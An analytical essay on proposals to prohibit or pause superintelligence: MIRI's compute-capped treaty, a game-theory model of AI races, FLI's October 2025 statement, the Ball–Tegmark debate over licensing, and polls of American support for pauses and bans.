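The plan is weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of the whole executive council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would have their own spies, and either could act without the council's approval. But if one nuclear power suspected the other of cheating, the agreement would give it little beyond the options it already had.

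Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there was no political will for such an agreement in 2025. They sketch a gradual route to one, beginning with joint declarations, hotlines and notice of large training runs.

### Whether the ban would stop ordinary frontier training

The MIRI draft would block the next ordinary frontier models as well as superintelligence. The largest training runs of 2025 used at least a hundred times as much compute as the draft allows, so every leading company would have to stop training new frontier models on the day the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues say they want to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research.

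They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they limited compute instead. Because they also don't know how much compute superintelligence would take, they had to set the limit some margin below any plausible estimate. The larger that margin, the more ordinary models the limit affects.

Aguirre's example cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Companies could have carried on normally in 2025, and perhaps for another year or so, before their training runs reached it. They could then have kept training new models up to the cap and made them better as methods improved. This is much closer to what most people probably imagine a ban on superintelligence to be, but it carries a larger risk that somebody builds something dangerous below the cap.

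In October 2023, FLI had distinguished the pursuit of AGI from the "commercial AI" it accepted. That distinction works for a medical scanner or a self-driving car. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same large training run may produce both a better office assistant and a step towards superintelligence. A regulator could try to license each run separately, but it would have to predict which models would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can do that. Without such predictions, an enforceable ban has to stop the growth of frontier training at some point, and campaigners can only choose how early to stop it.

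### The objection that each state gains by cheating

All four plans need rival countries to cooperate. A common objection is that even if every country would be better off with a moratorium, each would do better still by carrying on while the others stopped. Each country expects the others to do this, so they all race. An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument against FLI's 2025 statement. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

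Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, answered with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Two of its authors, including Aguirre, work with FLI, so it is partly a defence of their own proposal.

In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. One, the frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard. There are three possible results for a state:

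- It wins safely and gets a payoff of 1.
- Its rival wins safely and it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The winner loses control of its superintelligence and both states get −C, where C is the cost of the catastrophe.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. But if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, compared with no chance if the winner is a state that paused.

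Suppose that the other state pauses. Pausing is then also in a state's own interest if

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1

Here r is the risk from racing (0.15), L is the state's chance of losing if both pause, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and e is about 2.718. When σ is small, a little extra speed almost decides the race, so cheating is more tempting. It is also more tempting when losing is worse or more likely, and less tempting when racing is more dangerous.

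Roussel and colleagues use a similar formula for a state whose rival is racing. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost (C) above which neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause | Cost (C) above which a state should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
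| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

Unequal states have a different problem, because the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused. The frontrunner should then pause, whatever the laggard does, once the cost exceeds about 1.4. The laggard should keep racing until the cost exceeds about 3.6, because it has little hope of winning otherwise.

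### What the model assumes

The model shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest. Extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, so a leader who believed the model's other numbers would have reason to keep to a mutual pause. But the result depends on several assumptions that favour a moratorium.

"Pausing" in the model is closer to careful development than to a decades-long ban. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. Waiting carries no penalty in the model, and researchers always solve the problem eventually.

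The results also depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A government will act on its own estimate. If a leader thinks the risk is only 1%, and racing brings the same gain in speed as before, the cost needed for a stable mutual pause in the top row of the table rises from 1.6 to about 38. (In the original model, the gain in speed shrinks along with the risk, so the change is much smaller.) A leader who fears extinction may still put the cost above 38, but one who imagines a serious accident probably won't.

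Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications: both states know how bad a catastrophe would be, each acts as a single rational person, and the race ends when one of them wins. Real governments face elections, and more than two countries may eventually be able to compete. The researchers expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also say that self-interest may not be enough to make a moratorium feasible if countries can't verify each other's compliance.

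They argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would do serious harm. Their evidence includes the 2023 letter, the statement on extinction, President Biden's executive order and the British summit. Most of this dates from 2023 and 2024, and they don't mention that President Trump has since revoked Biden's order. They offer little evidence about the views of China's leaders, which matter just as much in the model, beyond the declaration China signed at the British summit.

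The model does help show what the MIRI inspections could achieve. If both states would like to pause but don't trust each other, inspectors can solve much of the problem by showing each that the other has stopped. But inspections alone won't stop a state that would gain by racing even if it knew its rival had stopped. Other countries would have to make racing less attractive through sanctions or threats, which the model leaves out and which would be hardest to use against the United States or China.

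## The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its one-sentence demand is for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong" public buy-in. A paragraph of context above the demand defines superintelligence and lists people's worries about it, from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

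In its 2023 letter, FLI had also asked for audits, regulators, watermarks and much else. None of those measures appears in the statement.

### What FLI left open

The prohibition covers development, so a company would break it by building a superintelligence even if it never released one. FLI gave no duration and no figure for training compute, although Aguirre had used a cap of 10^27 operations as an example in his plan seven months earlier. It also didn't name the companies that would have to stop or the governments that would have to stop them, whereas in 2023 it had addressed the laboratories first and governments second.

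The two conditions are a minimum, as was the 2023 letter's pause of "at least" six months. FLI wrote that the prohibition should not end before they are met, but did not require it to end afterwards. People who never want superintelligence could therefore sign, as could people who hope to see it in ten years.

The words "will be done" make the scientific condition stricter than it looks, because scientists must agree that superintelligence will be built safely, not just that it could be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but expect a company in a hurry to skip some of its steps, in which case the condition would not be met. In the press release, Hardin shortened the condition to the technology being "reliably safe and controllable", which loses this distinction.

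FLI gave no test for either condition. If 80% of AI researchers said in a survey that a project was safe, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the other 20%, people could reasonably disagree about whether there was a broad consensus. FLI also didn't specify whose support would count as public buy-in, or when it would be measured. Americans might favour a project that most Indians opposed, or favour it in January and oppose it in June.

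The public condition discouraged some people from signing. One commenter on Tegmark's online post explaining the statement, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), wrote that they would happily have signed if it had included only the scientific condition. The commenter didn't want polls or votes to decide the matter, and listed good things that the public had once opposed, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts and unleaded petrol. Another commenter answered that the condition doesn't require a referendum, and that people might have good reasons to reject even a safe superintelligence.

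A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less for ever. The reader is probably right about the history. But people could try most of those technologies and then change their minds, whereas FLI fears that nobody could reverse the arrival of a superintelligence. If FLI is right, the case for asking the public first is much stronger.

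### A strict definition and a loose one

The statement's definition covers only AI that significantly outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the press release, Hardin wrote "most" instead of "essentially all" and left out "significantly".

The looser wording could cover many more systems because AI's abilities are uneven. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark noted that AI was already better than people at speaking 200 languages and extremely good at maths, but far below human level at some other tasks. He has given long-term memory as an example of a weakness. A model could keep improving at its strengths until it beat everyone at most tasks and still be unable to remember what it had learned a week earlier, which would make it a superintelligence by Hardin's wording but not by the statement's.

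Journalists loosened the definition further. Bloomberg described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without saying at what. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) replaced superintelligence with AGI. It described AGI as AI that could perform many tasks better than humans, which chatbots already on sale could arguably do.

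AI systems were still far from superintelligence as the statement defined it. Tegmark, Bengio and others had just published a paper that defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. They scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%, and superintelligence lies well beyond 100% on that scale.

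One signatory thought FLI should have called for a ban on AGI itself. Commenting on Mowshowitz's article about the statement, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the signatory argued that nobody can build AGI and be sure of stopping there, because its owner could make it superhuman just by adding hardware to run it faster or run many copies. Another commenter also wanted AGI banned, but thought too few people yet agreed that avoiding superintelligence required stopping AGI. This commenter saw the statement as a way to establish what people did agree on.

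### Why FLI wrote it this way

FLI opened the statement by writing that many leading AI companies had the "stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade. By 2025, FLI could base its threshold on that goal rather than on an existing product, as it had with GPT-4 in 2023, and could ask the public whether it shared the goal.

Tegmark told The World that he had known the heads of these companies for years, and that they usually told him privately that superintelligence was more or less inevitable and so dangerous that only they could build it safely. He replied that it was not for "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco" to decide. This is his account of private conversations, but the companies were open about their ambition to build superintelligence.

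FLI also wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and also knows that everybody else does. Fifty senators who privately oppose superintelligence may all keep quiet if each thinks she is alone. A public list of names can show them that others agree, which may make them willing to speak even if nobody's opinion has changed. Tegmark had similarly said that the 2023 letter was meant to make it safe for people to admit they were worried.

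A statement like this works best if many people can sign it, so FLI had a reason to leave out the details. In his post, Tegmark wrote that experts should work out the wording of laws later, once there was political will for a ban. On social media he compared the proposal to a ban on child labour, which people rightly wanted before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He later called the statement's vagueness "a feature".

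Tegmark argues in his post that people who worry about AI safety belong to two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely, while the other doesn't want anyone to race to build it. He writes that making the public aware of this difference was "a key goal" of the October statement. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction alongside some of their fiercest critics. This time, Tegmark personally invited the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies to sign, and none did.

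Some of his readers objected to being sorted into two camps. One, who fit neither well, thought people should try hard for global coordination while also investing in safety in case coordination failed. This reader also thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. Anyone with these views could still sign the statement, because FLI did not ask any company to stop on its own.

FLI presented the prohibition as compatible with enthusiasm for AI. The statement opens with the health and prosperity that "innovative AI tools" may bring. Hardin wrote that the signatories wanted controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education, "rather than slowing down AI development". Several signatories also contrasted such tools with superintelligence, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

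The claim about not slowing down is slightly oversimplified. Tegmark expected the rules he wanted to slow the race to superintelligence noticeably, though he thought medicine and self-driving cars would advance faster. The contrast between tools and superintelligence also has the same weakness as FLI's 2023 exemption for "commercial AI", because a single general-purpose model can be both a tool and a step towards superintelligence.

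### Who signed, and how many

More than 800 people had signed the statement when FLI published it, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The public could then sign online, and by that evening FLI had announced more than 15,000 signatures. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 when he wrote his article, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 soon after.

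The statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, whose headline rounds the figure up. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine in ten signatures therefore came in the first ten days. The total is more than twice the number the institute claims for the 2023 letter.

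The signatories were also more varied than in 2023. They included:

- Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, among many AI scientists
- Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser
- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex
- evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI
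- Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese AI company Zhipu

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Tegmark offered people with this fear the option of promising to sign only if, say, ten colleagues did too.

Tegmark found that the first signatories had very different reasons for signing. Mullen saw losing control of a superintelligence as a threat to national security. Others disliked workers having to live on handouts from the government or an AI company, and many of the religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. Some of these people would object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, and the public condition gives them a reason to sign that the scientific condition alone would not.

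### A ban, a pause or neither

The signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at the University of New South Wales who has worked in AI for over thirty years, wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban", not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. Russell considered it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers thought might cause human extinction. He did not think it was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense.

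The statement's text gives some support to both Williams's and Russell's readings. Williams emphasises the prohibition, while Russell emphasises the conditions for ending it, which make it resemble the rules for any dangerous product. But Russell leaves out that the public would also have a say, whereas aircraft safety rules don't let voters refuse an aircraft that has passed every test.

Mowshowitz signed too, and insisted that the statement was "not a call to 'pause'". He read it as a narrow request that nobody, under present conditions, do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. He pointed out that the statement's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, any reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development during those years.

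This is a good reply to those critics, but it relies on their forecast. If superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, as some of the signatories feared, a prohibition would have to restrict the leading companies almost at once. If nobody could tell which training run would produce a superintelligence, the prohibition would also have to cover less capable systems, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

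In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger called the statement a pause, a reading Mowshowitz had ruled out. He wrote that he had held off signing earlier appeals for a pause because he hoped the laboratories would make more progress on alignment. He changed his mind after a month in which he thought AI's abilities had moved far beyond what anyone was prepared for. He wanted to gain time, and he promised a separate post on how a pause might work.

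Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, signed the statement because he opposes a rush to superintelligence, especially by letting AI systems improve themselves. But he dislikes the idea of an AI regulator modeled on drug regulators, which is how Tegmark would enforce the prohibition. He also thinks a ban by one country alone would carry competitive risks that campaigners can't easily dismiss.

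People also disagreed about whether to reject superintelligence forever or accept a safe one. Commenters under Tegmark's post gave the protest groups Stop AI and PauseAI as examples of the two views. Several thought the disagreement could be settled later, because both groups wanted the same thing for now and a later generation could lift any ban. They were probably right about campaigners, but the difference mattered a great deal to the statement's best-known critic.

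### Ball's objection to "until proven safe"

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had worked in the Trump White House and helped to write its AI Action Plan. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building one, or at least large parts of one. A ban that lasts until safety is shown would therefore have to let someone do that building, which requires what Ball called a "sanctioned venue and institution". A group of governments would then control the most powerful technology ever made, on top of their armies and police. He thought this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

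Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz answered that Krishnan and Ball were offering only two choices, to build superintelligence as soon as possible or to create a world body with unchecked power. He didn't accept that these were the only choices, or that opposing the first meant endorsing the second.

Scott Alexander replied to Ball along similar lines. He defended vague statements of values, arguing that they show many people care about an issue and that experts can then work out specific plans. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about how governments would carry out the prohibition, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

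Ball conceded that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He wrote that he would have remained silent if FLI had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". The "until proven safe" condition worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under it.

His argument about monopoly leads him to object less to a permanent ban than to a temporary one. Under a permanent ban, nobody needs to gather evidence about superintelligence, so nobody needs special permission to build it.

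Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, was surprised. He imagined that FLI had added the conditions as a compromise, to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball. Mowshowitz agreed, and suspected that Ball was wrong about himself and would have objected to "never" too, in different words. That seems likely, since Ball's other objections, about defining superintelligence and getting countries to cooperate, apply equally to a permanent ban.

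"Until proven safe" is also Ball's wording. FLI asked for a consensus among scientists, which doesn't strictly require building superintelligence first. Scientists might reach a consensus by studying weaker systems or developing better theory. But Ball is right that FLI left a gap by not specifying who should do this work or how far they could go. If nobody is allowed to go far enough to convince the scientists, the prohibition will unintentionally become permanent.

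Kokotajlo thought the statement was basically common sense. He remembered colleagues at OpenAI saying they needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let them build it. But he accepted that the statement was not a detailed policy proposal and that "much work remains to be done". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he and five co-authors published their own proposal in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence to 2040, whereas FLI gave no date. It would also slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries.

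### Whether a law would have to define superintelligence

Ball had offered to discuss this with Tegmark in person, and they later debated it on the podcast Doom Debates. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* contains the transcript.

Ball began by arguing that a law banning superintelligence has to define it, and he feared that any workable definition would also cover systems people want. He asked listeners to imagine an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences, does useful AI research, and is better than everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. He thought that in practice lawmakers would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

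Ball's imaginary system shows why the wording of the definition matters. It might well outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and so meet the definition in FLI's press release, but it might not meet the statement's own definition if it were still poor at, for instance, persuasion or planning. A regulator would have to decide whether the system qualified before anyone had built it, when there would be little evidence.

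Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could name harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. If credible experts thought a company's system could cause such harm, the company would have to convince independent experts that it wouldn't. The independent experts would turn the company away until it could do so.

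Tegmark illustrated this with thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He argued that a law against drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs would have been a poor response, because the next drug might damage their kidneys instead. It works better to make companies test for side effects in general. He claimed that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 worldwide. Few of them were American because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug without better evidence, which supports his argument for testing better than his own version does.

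Tegmark's approach removes one definition, but someone must still decide which systems are powerful enough to need approval. He suggested several classes, with easy requirements for a translation program and hard ones for AI that designs proteins or DNA. But a general-purpose model can both translate and help with biology, so the regulator would have to judge its overall abilities, which is close to the problem Ball had raised.

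Somebody must also decide what would count as evidence that a system won't overthrow a government. Ball noted that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific facts about parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, rather than proof that an aircraft will never crash. He didn't know what the equivalent facts would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball thought that if Tegmark could turn his worry into a test that enough credible people supported, the laboratories would probably run it without a law requiring it.

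### Who would use the power to refuse

Ball worried more about what a regulator would do with its power. He imagined a law requiring the nine Supreme Court justices to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support it, but it wouldn't concern him much, because he expected the justices to approve a useful model unanimously. But he thought a panel that included trade unions and other interest groups might reject the same model because it threatened jobs. He expected real regulation to work more like that panel, with established industries using it to block competition.

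Tegmark accepted that this could become very political. He offered to start with one light requirement and leave the rest to later debate. A company would have to make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the US government. This is close to the narrow vote that Ball said wouldn't trouble him. They still disagreed about whether the public should trust companies to spot the danger. Ball suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have released their drug either if they had known what it would do.

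Ball preferred to let people use a technology, let courts deal with the harm it does, and base standards on experience. He conceded that lawsuits don't help against the worst outcomes. A company that caused a pandemic might owe $100 trillion, which it could never pay. But he thought governments could guard against that danger in other ways, such as by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.

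When Tegmark asked, Ball said that safety standards for general AI models might arrive only after superintelligence. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars but fails when a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. Governments don't wait for the first accident before regulating the sale of hydrogen bombs.

Ball has changed his mind about AI risk in response to evidence. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he wasn't convinced that larger models would soon help anyone make biological weapons. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and he judged that the risk had risen. A year later he supported a narrower California law, SB 53. He had seen no comparable evidence for the risk of human extinction, and wanted somebody to show him how it would happen.

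The host, Liron Shapira, thought the whole disagreement was about how likely a catastrophe was. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies could legally release a superintelligence without approval. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously.

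Shapira is right that a much higher estimate would probably change Ball's policies. But Ball also believes that a licensing regime could make AI less safe, and that it makes it more likely that a small, barely legitimate elite will rule over everyone else. Someone who shared Tegmark's fears could still agree with Ball about that.

### Whether this is licensing again

Early in the debate, Ball said that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime instead of a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark agreed, and said the regime was inspired by how governments treat other technology. The proposal is essentially the "FDA for AI" he wanted in September 2023.

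Tegmark sees no contradiction between licensing superintelligence and prohibiting it. In his post, he described the FDA's rules as "a strict ban" on releasing medicines that haven't yet passed clinical trials. Licensing and prohibition have the same effect as long as nobody can show that a superintelligence would be safe. Tegmark expected that no company could show this yet, and he thought it would be fine if doing so took 20 years.

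Tegmark's scheme and the statement would differ once a company had good evidence of safety. A drug regulator doesn't ask whether the public wants a new drug, so under Tegmark's scheme the company could get a licence for a superintelligence that most people opposed, which the statement would not allow. Leaving out public support is a large omission, given that Tegmark had told The World that everybody needs to have a say, and that FLI had published a survey alongside the statement in which 64% of Americans wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety.

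Licensing would be stricter than the prohibition in other ways. Each applicant for a licence would have to make its own case, whereas governments could lift the prohibition for everyone, including careless developers, once the statement's conditions were met. Licensing would also cover models far short of superintelligence if they might help terrorists, so it could affect ordinary frontier models that Mowshowitz thought the prohibition would not reach for years.

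Tegmark spoke mostly about requiring a regulator's approval before a company sells or launches a system, but FLI wants to prohibit development. So Albergotti's objection from 2023, that approval may come too late, still applies. Tegmark's example of nuclear power fits the statement better, because a company needs permission before it starts to build a reactor.

Without an equivalent of a small drug trial, regulators would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems. Ball's question about how anyone could gather the evidence therefore applies to licensing as much as to a ban.

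Tegmark's answer therefore turns the prohibition back into licensing, which is a different demand from the one that more than 70,000 people signed. In his closing remarks, Ball complained that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself. The complaint is fair, though Tegmark had said all along that the statement was meant to create the will for a law that others would have to write.

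## What opinion surveys found about pausing and prohibiting

Three days before FLI published the October 2025 statement, it released a survey of American adults in which 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until somebody had proved it safe or never created. By then, pollsters had been asking Americans about restraining AI for two and a half years. The share of respondents favouring some kind of halt or ban has ranged from 21% to 82% since 2023, depending mostly on what the pollster proposed to stop and which alternatives it offered.

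Most of these pollsters questioned between 1,000 and 2,500 people online. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of plus or minus three or four points, so the difference between 58% in one survey and 61% in another could easily be chance. The margin accounts only for chance variation in who answers, not for the effects of wording or people's habit of forming an opinion on the spot because a pollster asks for one.

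### The six-month pause in the polls of 2023

On 3 April, five days after the press began covering FLI's letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

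That question mentioned the people who wanted a pause but not their critics. To find out whether this had affected the answers, YouGov ran a second poll from 7 to 11 April and randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings:

- Without any arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it.
- With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it.
- With the original wording and a sentence from critics, who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

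Other writers often quote the range as 58% to 61%, but YouGov's article gives 57% for the first wording. Because YouGov assigned the wordings at random, any difference must come from the wording or from chance. Each group had about 330 people, which gives a margin of error of about five points, so chance could explain the whole difference. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried.

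With the original wording, support was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a larger gap than between any two wordings in the experiment. The first poll was taken right after the letter came out, and YouGov had just asked the same respondents whether AI would overtake human intelligence. Support may have fallen a little as news coverage faded, or the earlier question may have made respondents more cautious.

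Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults later in April and found less support, with 51% for a pause, 25% against and 20% neutral. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and added that others disagreed. It thought this more balanced wording might explain the lower figure. But YouGov also mentioned the critics in one version of its question and still found 60% support. The neutral option may explain more of the gap.

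Rethink Priorities also found that 72% of respondents worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and that more people expected AI to do good than harm. It warned that there might be "little mass appeal" for stances more extreme than the public's own.

In the same poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. So a month after FLI's letter, Tegmark's preferred form of regulation already had much more support than the pause the letter called for.

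### Bans that already had majority support in 2023

Whether people supported a ban depended heavily on what it would forbid. In March 2023 the pollster Public First asked 2,052 people about "banning new research into AI", and 24% thought it a good idea, while 48% thought it a bad one. Such a ban would have stopped much research that nobody considers dangerous. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes this result.

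In mid-2023, the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies attitudes to non-human minds, questioned 1,099 adults in an extra round of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results. According to the institute's summary for policymakers, 69% supported a six-month pause, 63% a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems.

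This is the best comparison from 2023 because the same people answered questions about both a pause and a ban. Support for the ban was only six points lower, although an enforced ban would be far more drastic than a six-month pause.

The AIMS figures can be discounted somewhat because of acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. When asked about support, 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI down, but when the Sentience Institute asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. Those figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people would apparently agree with either version. Subtracting 8 points from the 63% who supported the ban leaves a majority of 55%, though the true effect could be larger.

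Most of the respondents also supported global bans on developing sentience in AI (70%), on AI-enhanced humans (71%) and on hybrids of robots and humans (72%). Some may have been expressing a general unease about strange technology rather than a firm view on each ban.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, commissioned the poll behind the other well-known figure from that year. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters between 2 and 6 September. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

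It is less clear that these voters wanted a ban. PC Gamer also describes the question as being about whether regulation should aim at "delaying" superintelligence, and people who want to delay a technology don't necessarily want to prevent it. The AI Policy Institute's press release for the survey, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, doesn't include the result.

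Two months earlier, AIPI had asked a similar sample about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". Only 49% supported it and 25% opposed it. Perhaps people were put off by the idea of legal enforcement, or by the word "research", which Public First had also used. A pause would also have affected companies immediately, while prohibiting superintelligence would not have taken away anything most people were using.

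| Pollster, 2023 | Sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | 2,052 adults | Ban on new research into AI | 24% | 48% |
| YouGov, April | 1,000 citizens, in three groups | Six-month pause on some AI development | 57–61% | 19–22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults | Pause on some AI research | 51% | 25% |
| Sentience Institute, May to July | 1,099 adults | Six-month pause | 69% | – |
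| Sentience Institute, May to July | 1,099 adults | Ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% | – |
| AIPI, July | 1,001 voters | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| AIPI, September | 1,118 voters | Regulation to prevent (or delay) superintelligence | 63% | 16% |

In 2023, a prohibition on superintelligence therefore polled about as well as a six-month pause. Campaigners could have known this by September, when the pause FLI had proposed would have ended, but FLI didn't publicly call for such a prohibition for another two years. If surveys persuaded FLI to change its demand, it either took a long time to be persuaded or learned something new in 2025.

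### What the 64% in FLI's survey measured

The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI reported on 19 October that 73% supported robust regulation of AI, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and 5% supported "fast, unregulated development".

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents knew more about the subject than people in an ordinary poll. They read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. They rated reasons for building it, such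 as ending disease, and reasons against, such as the possible extinction of humanity.

This is a fair way to find out what people think after considering the subject for a few minutes, but it doesn't show what they thought beforehand. The remark about months or weeks could also have made some of them more cautious, since that would leave little time to correct a mistake.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a figure of 64% for two different questions. In one, about how superhuman AI should be developed, the 64% combines the 30% of people who thought it never should be with the 34% or so who thought it should be developed only once it was confirmed to be controllable and safe.

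In the other, people said whether they supported various approaches to advanced AI. An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe also had 64% support. In the survey, "advanced AI" included expert-level systems as well as superhuman ones, so this pause would begin earlier and stop more than a prohibition on superintelligence would.

Only the first question is close to the statement, and the match is imperfect. The statement would allow superintelligence if the conditions were met, which is what about 34% of people wanted. The 30% who answered "never" want a permanent ban. They would presumably prefer the statement to no restriction, so a campaigner might count them as supporters, but many of them would object to lifting the ban if the conditions were met.

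FLI also summarised the condition as "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI is safe, while Bryson Gillette's summary refers only to confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. A person could want proof of safety without wanting scientists to decide when it has been provided. However, when Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, closely followed by government regulators. Neither summary includes a question about the statement's other condition, strong public support.

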